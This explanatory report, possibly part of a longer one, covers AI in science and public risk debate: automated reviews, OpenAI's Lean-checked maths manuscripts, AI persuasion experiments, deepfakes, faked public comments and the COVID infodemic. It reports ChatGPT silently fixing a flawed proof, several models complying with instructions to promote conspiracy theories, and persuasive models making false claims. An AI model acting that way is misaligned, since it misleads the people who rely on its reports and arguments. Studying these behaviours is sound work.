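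Replication should catch fakes eventually, and AI can do part of it by rerunning the analysis when a paper comes with its data and code. Brodeur and colleagues (2025) gave social-science papers to 103 teams, some working without AI, some with ChatGPT's help, and some leaving most of the work to ChatGPT. The last group reproduced the results far less often, and the teams without AI found more of the serious errors. Today's models write code much better than the 2024 models those teams used, so the gap has probably narrowed. But rerunning an analysis only shows that the numbers follow from the data, and it will work just as well if a paper mill made up the data.

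### Assessing the literature

Panels decide whether a chemical is hazardous by reading all the relevant studies, often hundreds of papers, and giving more weight to the better ones. A thorough review can take a team more than a year. Cao and colleagues (2025) built a system called otto-SR that uses language models to select studies and extract their data. They report that it repeated and updated 12 medical reviews in two days, work they estimate would have taken people about 12 years in total. The developers tested their own system, so the result needs an independent check. But even a much smaller gain would matter to an agency with thousands of unassessed chemicals.

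Language models can also find forgotten work. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems were still listed as open because the keeper of the list had missed those papers. An OpenAI manager had claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 solved the problems itself. A language model could presumably find an overlooked report of liver damage in the same way.

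A faster review does not help if many of the studies are fake. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several reviews found that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, greatly reduced deaths. Much of the benefit disappeared once researchers excluded trials with signs of fabrication, including a large Egyptian trial in which a London medical student had noticed problems. An automated review would have needed to look beyond that trial's summary to find a reason to exclude it.

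### Earlier warnings

The best evidence that AI can find hazards sooner comes from weather forecasting. Lam and colleagues (2023) found that Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from four decades of weather records, was more accurate than the leading conventional model on 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into daily use beside its conventional one. The centre says the AI model is up to 20% more accurate on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. Nearing and colleagues (2024) found that an AI system could predict extreme river floods five days ahead about as reliably as an established global system could estimate them on the day, even on rivers without gauges.

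Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all strong hurricanes from an AI model's training data to test how it would handle events unlike those it was trained on. The model consistently underestimated the strongest storms, but it did better when its training data included such storms from another ocean. That is reassuring for weather, where few events are completely new, but less so for new chemicals and diseases.

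Automated outbreak detection has a mixed record. On the night of 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, issued an alert about a cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan, but rated its seriousness as only middling. ProMED, a network of human experts, published a more detailed warning the same night. Both relied on reports from people in China who had already noticed something wrong. An earlier system, Google Flu Trends, estimated influenza from internet searches instead of such reports. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) showed that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

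In toxicology, software is most useful for deciding what to test first. In a project led by the US Environmental Protection Agency, 17 research groups pooled 48 models to predict which of about 32,000 chemicals might mimic the hormone oestrogen, and picked out around 4,000 for further testing (Mansouri et al., 2016). No agency could test 32,000 chemicals in animals, so even an imperfect shortlist is valuable. But if the models miss a chemical, it may be a long time before anyone examines it again.

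AI can also catch mistakes in papers that people have already reviewed. Sholto David, a biologist who looks for image fraud, checked 715 papers in the journal *Toxicology Reports* by eye and then with a program called Imagetwin. He found inappropriate duplicate images in 115 of them, including 41 he had missed by eye. In late 2024, a widely reported paper warned about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. Its authors had multiplied 60 by 7,000 and got 42,000, so exposure looked close to the safe limit when it was less than a tenth of it. A chemist at McGill University spotted the error, which inspired the Black Spatula Project, whose volunteers use language models to look for similar mistakes. In 2025 they estimated that about one alert in ten was false. Alerts with that error rate are useful as long as somebody checks them before accusing anyone.

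### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

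Checking the manuscripts took longer. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised another 14. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problem in its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

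Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a machine-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a third describes a colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he is concerned about the more than half that no machine has checked.

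### What a proof checker can do

About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program checks each one against fixed rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof, nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote it. Producing and checking such a proof can be fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its model took 88 hours to find a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

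People still have to check that the formal statement means what the authors say it means. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) warns that "Lean-verified" should not settle this by itself. The Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, concerns a fluid under a specially designed outside force, a case Klainerman finds much more questionable than a fluid with no outside force.

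The written proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the right factors without saying it had corrected them, and Lean accepted the result, although the written proof was still wrong.

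They found similar gaps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Anders Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The final theorem can therefore be correct even if the paper explains poorly why it is true. This is a problem for mathematicians who want to build on the argument, but a smaller one than having no checker at all.

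### Why toxicology has no equivalent

A computer can confirm a mathematical theorem because the theorem follows from axioms. Whether a solvent causes liver cancer can't be derived from axioms, so someone has to expose animals to it, or find people who have worked with it, and then wait. Software can check the arithmetic in the resulting paper, as it could have done for the paper on kitchen utensils, and it can rerun the statistics. It cannot tell from the paper whether the animal experiment took place or whether the factory workers also drank more alcohol than their neighbours.

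Weather forecasting avoids most of this difficulty because forecasters can check each forecast against the weather within days. By contrast, a standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer follows about 400 rats for two years. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, often appears more than thirty years after exposure. Automated laboratories may shorten some chemical and biological tests, but they cannot shorten the delay between exposure and disease in people.

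AI tends to produce suspicions about hazards faster than anyone can confirm them. This helps if agencies can rank the suspicions well and laboratories can test the most worrying ones. If the number of tests stays the same, a company that wants to delay regulation will also find it easier to produce a plausible study disputing a hazard, and a panel may need years to decide who is right. Laboratories, long-term health studies and monitoring stations can settle such disputes, but governments have to pay for them well in advance.

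## What AI does to public deliberation about risk

A scientific panel can agree that a chemical is dangerous without anyone using less of it. Public debate helps turn such a finding into action.

Public debate puts hazards on the agenda, as American newspapers did for CFCs when ozone loss was still a prediction. It exposes weak reasoning, because opponents look for flaws in each other's arguments. Debate about leaded petrol died down after 1926, which helps explain why Robert Kehoe's claim that some lead in the body was natural went unchallenged for so long. Debate can also make costly rules acceptable. Many Americans had given up spray cans before the government banned CFCs in most of them. The French government, by contrast, had not persuaded the drivers who would pay its higher fuel taxes, and it dropped a planned increase in December 2018 after weeks of protest.

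AI can change public debate by persuading people in conversation, by making fakes so easy to produce that people can more readily deny real evidence, and by giving people private answers in place of shared news. Researchers have measured persuasion far more thoroughly than the effects of fakes or private answers.

### Persuasion by conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement between these participants and a group that had no persuasive conversation.

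The most persuasive strategy was to offer a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

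Even a small AI model can be persuasive. In one study, researchers trained a separate model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 drafts of each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger OpenAI model from 2024.

The more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims the researchers checked were accurate. For a newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when they told it to argue with facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods did not seem to help, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. They may be a by-product of making so many claims.

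*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
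|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Their results then improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

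AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also poor at spotting errors. They were about as likely to feel that a partner had made things up whether a large or small share of the partner's claims were false.

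Most of the effect faded. When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

A separate experiment let participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Attitudes are also an unreliable guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that these did not correspond to the effects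 on attitudes, and that conversations containing a lot of information were less effective at getting people to act.

### Correcting false beliefs and planting them

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choosing by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that evidence rarely changed the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories.

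Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used two experiments with 2,193 Americans to look for the cause. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered average belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 0-to-100 scale. The results were similar when the AI openly set out to change people's minds, when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate, and when the AI was told only to inform. But when it had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Most versions had about 130 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about six points.

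In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the person's reasons for believing lowered it by 11.8 points. A health agency could therefore get much of the benefit from well-researched letters, if it had enough staff who knew the answers.

False beliefs about new hazards are harder to correct because there are fewer facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI conversations about conspiracy theories within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Across 1,514 participants, the conversations reduced belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did, and they worked better than a fact sheet.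 Later effects were mixed. After the attack on Trump, when little was known about the gunman, the AI relied more on urging caution and recommending credible sources.

That advice is sensible for most rumours, but early warnings about hazards often contradict the official account too. Someone who said in 1960 that industry money had distorted research on lead would have been right, but a chatbot trained on the literature published by then might well have convinced them that they were wrong.

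The same method can also make people less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The ordinary version gave similar results. A conversation changes minds by supplying many relevant claims, which the listener cannot check as they arrive, so false claims can work about as well as true ones.

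An AI told to use only accurate arguments still lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 11 points when arguing against it, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for it. Developers can also build this restraint into a model. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

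An accuracy rule cannot stop someone from choosing true facts that give a false impression. Kehoe did find lead in the bodies of Mexican villagers, and a company defending a chemical today could give an AI hundreds of equally genuine findings. Corrections do work. After a second conversation rebutted the AI's false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew whom they had misled and could correct them at once, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

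### People who can ignore the message

Participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments earned about £12 an hour and typically spent 14 minutes in each conversation, but someone who gets a text from a campaign can delete it. If 1% of the people a campaign contacts stay for a full conversation that moves them by 12.9 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is 0.13 points. If the effect fades as it did in the experiment, the average shift is about 0.02 points some months later.

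People may also resent being contacted by an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain judged hypothetical outreach from a political campaign. They reacted worse when the outreach came from an AI, and also when it aimed to persuade.

This limit matters less for chatbots that people already choose to use. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines every week does not need to be persuaded to start a conversation, and repeated exposure might make up for the fading, though researchers have not yet tested this.

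Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Michigan, plotting with allies inside a Trojan horse. Strategists interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought many of the advertisements were too absurd to work.

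They may be right, but the result is weak evidence. Democrats did well across the country, and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements. A short video also cannot answer a viewer's objections, so we would learn little about conversations from its failure.

Foreign campaigns had trouble reaching a wide audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes three China-linked groups of accounts that got most of their attention from their own circles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Iranian operatives got around this problem by using ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. Readers of those stories had no reason to think they were dealing with an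 AI.

### Fakes and the denial of real evidence

A deepfake is a synthetic recording or image of something that did not happen. One danger is that people will believe it. Another, which the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend, is that once people know convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can say it is fake.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to war crimes trials. A commander filmed giving an unlawful order can claim that somebody cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if it doesn't convince the judges, because the court may still have to deal with it. A company could similarly claim that a leaked video of its workers tipping solvent into a river is fake. If experts need three weeks to authenticate the video, the public may have lost interest by then.

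Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a report of a scandal as misinformation gained support when the report was in writing, but generally not when it was on video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so false denials of video reports may work better now.

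People's politics may affect whether they believe a fake more than its quality does. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to an AI-generated recording, shared in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order an attack on civilians. Only 10.3% of comments raised the possibility of AI. People mostly judged the recording by who had shared it and whether it fitted their political views. If that is typical, better detection tools will help courts and newsrooms more than they help public debate. Ahmed reports that most of the ordinary chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

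Much of the evidence about hazards is fairly hard to dismiss as fake because other people can repeat the measurements. Anyone who doubted the Halley team's ozone readings could check the satellite data. But the first sign of a hazard is often a resident's video, a worker's photograph or a leaked memo, and these are the easiest to dismiss. The liar's dividend is therefore likely to do the most damage early, before scientists have taken samples.

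### Private answers

Newspapers expose readers to subjects they did not ask about. In 1975, an American looking for the baseball scores could come across a story about how spray cans might be damaging the ozone layer. A chatbot mostly answers the questions its users type, and hardly anyone would have thought to ask about that risk.

The Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report*, a survey covering 48 markets, found that 7% of people, and 15% of those under 25, used chatbots for news each week. AI answers also affect people who never open a chatbot. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to Google search pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. Fewer clicks mean less money for the newsrooms that would have to investigate a hazard.

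Chatbots' answers vary in quality. In 2025, public broadcasters from 18 countries checked about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Chatbots have improved since then, and people who search the internet on their own also make mistakes. In experiments in Britain, Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet.

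When a newspaper makes an error, rivals, experts and the company concerned can see it and complain, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. One exception is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which users call into public arguments where others can see and dispute what it writes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the leading models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. There is little direct evidence yet on whether private answers change which hazards reach the public agenda.

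### Public consultations

In the United States, agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 potential regulations. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence overall, while those from governments, universities and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Agencies can therefore learn things from consultations that the regulated industry does not tell them.

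Public comment periods are easy to flood. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The fake comments relied heavily on stolen or invented names and repetitive text, which investigators could spot. In 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a Medicaid proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments submitted, and people could not tell them from real ones. He told the government what he had done and withdrew them.

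In a more recent case, in June 2025, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles area rejected a plan to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces after receiving more than 20,000 comments against it. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the comments had come through an AI-powered campaigning service, and that some of the people the agency contacted said they had not written the comments sent in their names. It is unclear whether the comments changed any votes.

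Small consultations may be easier to distort. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that when governments asked the public about AI policy, Australia received 510 comments, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. In an afternoon, one lobbyist with a chatbot could produce more comments than Colombia received.

Agencies can use AI to cope with the volume of comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes software that groups comments by the issue they raise, flags near-duplicates, and counts form letters as a sign of public concern but not as separate technical evidence. Officials would then answer each distinct objection once, however many people sent it. This would make flooding an agency with comments less useful, although a fake comment with an original argument would still get through.

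### Drafting common ground

AI may also help people deliberate. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members see the most promising drafts and criticise the winning one, and the system then revises it.

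The researchers tested the system with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The statements also gave weight to minority views. The preference is modest, but it could serve thousands of groups at once, and trained human mediators are scarce.

Later work has mostly been about the purpose of such a system. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that it could show where a group agrees and disagrees, as an agenda for the next discussion, without having to produce agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system built to maximise endorsement might also favour vague statements that nobody minds. In practice, such systems are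 also limited because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, though people who took no part in an argument may be less willing to accept a result that leaves them worse off.

The Habermas Machine's main weakness in deliberation about hazards is that it does not inform its participants. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. Five neighbours can reach a fair and sincere agreement that the local solvent plant is safe, but they may still be wrong if nobody has tested the water.

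## Social media and the COVID-19 infodemic as a precedent for crisis response

COVID-19 is probably the best precedent for how AI might affect a society's response to a crisis, because it was the first pandemic of its size since social media became common. In March 2020, people had to decide within days whether it was safe to visit their parents. They could not wait for evidence, as neighbours arguing about a solvent plant can wait for a water test, and most of what they knew about the new virus came from a phone or a television.

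The American commentator David Rothkopf coined the word *infodemic* in 2003, during the SARS outbreak, and the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in February 2020. WHO's *Infodemic* defines the term as too much information, including false or misleading information, during a disease outbreak. True information counts too, because people who receive a lot of conflicting advice may not be able to tell which is right. According to WHO, infodemics lead people to risk their health and mistrust health authorities, and can worsen or prolong outbreaks.

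For a false or misleading message to damage public health, people have to see it (exposure), accept it (belief), act differently because of it (behaviour), and then fall ill or infect others as a result (harm). If one of these steps seldom leads to the next, a falsehood with millions of views may do little damage.

All four links held in Iran in early 2020. A rumour spread that drinking alcohol protected people from the virus. Alcohol is illegal there, so people bought bootleg spirits, some of which contained methanol. Officials counted more than 700 deaths from alcohol poisoning in about seven weeks. Some of the dead had probably never heard the rumour, but far fewer people died this way in a normal year. The effects of most other rumours are much harder to trace.

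### From false posts to vaccination

Sahil Loomba, Heidi Larson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on vaccine misinformation in September 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Dunning's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, they asked 8,000 people in Britain and the United States whether they would accept one. In each country, 3,000 people then saw misinformation that had circulated widely that summer, while another 1,000 saw factual information. Beforehand, 54.1% of the British group and 42.5% of the American group said they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. Compared with the factual posts, the misinformation lowered those shares by 6.2 and 6.4 percentage points. Posts that sounded scientific seemed to reduce willingness the most.

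Everyone in the experiment's main group saw five misleading posts, whereas many real users saw none. Larson said that the experiment could not reproduce a real social media platform. People's stated intentions also predicted their behaviour poorly. By the end of 2021, about nine in ten British people aged 12 and over had received at least one dose. Around 30% of respondents in each country had been unsure but leaning towards yes, and many of them evidently were vaccinated. A person who moved from "definitely" to "probably" after reading a false post may still have been vaccinated.

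Other experiments have found similarly modest effects. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. It also cites a study in which the amount of vaccine misinformation shared by Twitter users in a US county predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. But something else, such as local news about a side effect, could have caused both.

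### A small and eager audience

Many researchers think the public greatly overestimates how much misinformation people see. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the evidence and concludes that exposure is low on average and concentrated among people who look for it. In one dataset, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content from 2016 to 2019. These people mostly held strong views already, so another false article was unlikely to change what they did.

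Large view counts can be misleading because the platforms are so big. The 20 most widely viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776 million views, which was 0.04% of all US Facebook views. Counts of likes and shares are also misleading, because people share some posts to mock them and read many that they never share.

Budak and colleagues also doubt that recommendation algorithms are mainly to blame. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order an algorithm chose. They saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months.

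Surveys can exaggerate belief as well as exposure. In 2020 a widely reported American survey found that 4% of people said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves from the virus. Leib Litman and colleagues repeated it with questions designed to catch careless or joking respondents, some of whom claimed to have recently had a fatal heart attack. After removing these respondents, they found no evidence that anyone had swallowed cleaning products for this purpose. Ordinary polls also exaggerate belief, but less severely. Robert Luskin and colleagues found that more than 90% of 180 media survey questions about false beliefs offered no "don't know" option. In their own test, 25% of answers were wrong in the usual format, but only 5% of people were both wrong and confident.

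This case is strongest for rich democracies. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more falsehoods, especially where the press is weak or censored. Most Facebook users lived outside the United States in 2020, but those countries received only 13% of the time the company spent finding and handling false or misleading content. Scientific American reports that researchers still disagree, with some arguing that misinformation is a bigger threat than the public thinks.

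### A headline with 55 million views

In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published a study that measured exposure and persuasion together. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured how each one affected their intention to get vaccinated. Headlines suggesting that the vaccine was harmful to health reduced that intention the most, whether or not they were true. The researchers then used readers' ratings and language software to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine links popular on Facebook between January and March 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of people who viewed the link.

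CIDRAP's *Study* gives enough figures to check the calculation roughly. Facebook had about 233 million American users, and links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, about one for every 27 users. Seeing a false claim lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points, so the average drop across all users should be about 0.06 points, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05. Unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines had a smaller effect per view, but they received hundreds of millions of views and lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, about 46 times as much as the flagged links.

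The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was investigating. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged links. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article.

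These results support the critics on outright falsehoods, which hardly anyone saw. Watts co-wrote both papers. But the results also show that low exposure to falsehoods doesn't mean misleading information did little harm. Most of the estimated damage came from ordinary news, which reached people who would never have visited an anti-vaccine website.

Nobody observed whether the people who saw these headlines got vaccinated. The estimate assumes that a headline has much the same effect in a social media feed as in a survey, and that the effects of several headlines add up. Both assumptions could make the total too high. On the other hand, the data covered only links, not videos, photographs or written posts. MIT Sloan reports an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content. For comparison, 2.28% of 233 million is about 5.3 million,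 so the 3 million figure allows for people who do not act on their intentions.

It is also hard to see what Facebook should have done about the *Tribune* story, because hiding every frightening but unproven report would have hidden some real warnings. In April 2021, American health agencies paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six women developed a rare kind of blood clot, and the vaccine turned out to be the likely cause. A headline about the first of those women would have looked much like the *Tribune*'s headline about the doctor.

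### Television and presidents

The clearest evidence that a misleading message caused deaths comes from television. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2020) compared the two most popular cable news shows in the United States, both on Fox News. Tucker Carlson warned his viewers about the virus from early February 2020, while Sean Hannity at first dismissed the danger and began to change his position only in late February. Hannity's viewers took precautions later than Carlson's, and areas with greater exposure to Hannity's show went on to have more cases and deaths.

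People who watch Hannity may differ from people who watch Carlson in ways that affect their health. The researchers therefore controlled for many local characteristics. They also used a second method based on differences in viewing that had little to do with the hosts, such as how many people in an area usually had a television on when Hannity's show began. Both methods gave the same broad result. Because the two audiences watched the same channel and mostly shared a political party, comparing them is better than comparing Fox viewers with everyone else.

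Giving people a reason to want accurate news may not be enough to change this. In *Opinions as Facts* (2022), Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues found that people across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news even when the researchers offered them large rewards for learning objective facts.

Political leaders had similar effects. In March 2020 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, compared COVID-19 to a "little flu" in a national address. Using mobile phone location data, Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata found that social distancing then weakened in places that had voted for Bolsonaro, relative to places that had not. Social media no doubt spread clips of the speech further, but he could reach his supporters without an algorithm.

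### Sharing at speed

Fast, open communication also helped scientists respond. On 11 January 2020, Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney, posted the first public genome of the virus on an open website on behalf of a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai, then announced it on Twitter. Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. On 13 January, WHO published a German test for the virus. By then the American company Moderna had settled on the genetic sequence for its vaccine, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. In the SARS outbreak, about five months passed between the first known cases and a published genome. Better sequencing machines explain much of the difference, but a vaccine company can't use a genome until somebody releases it.

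Scientists also shared findings without waiting for journals. Nicholas Fraser and colleagues counted more than 125,000 scientific articles about COVID-19 within ten months of the first confirmed case, including more than 30,000 preprints. In June 2020 a British trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The government approved its use in hospitals the same day, and the preprint followed within a week. Some preprints were terrible. One, posted on 31 January 2020, claimed suspicious similarities between the new virus and HIV. Other scientists explained its flaws on Twitter and in the comments beneath it, and its authors withdrew it within days.

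The public had better data too. Lauren Gardner and her student Ensheng Dong at Johns Hopkins University put a map of cases online on 22 January, before most health ministries had anything similar. It became a standard source for newspapers and governments.

These scientists could publish quickly to a worldwide audience without official permission, and the same freedom helped rumours spread. Officials who try to suppress rumours can therefore suppress warnings as well. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues in a private chat about patients with what looked like SARS. Police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. He later caught the virus and died. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that governments have arrested or imprisoned more than 120 journalists under misinformation laws since 2016.

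### When the authorities were wrong

Some of the most damaging claims came from the institutions meant to correct false ones. On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public, but added that health workers needed them. Readers could reasonably wonder why masks would protect health workers but not them. His main worry was a shortage, and he could have said only that. Five weeks later the CDC recommended that everyone wear a cloth face covering where it was hard to keep a distance.

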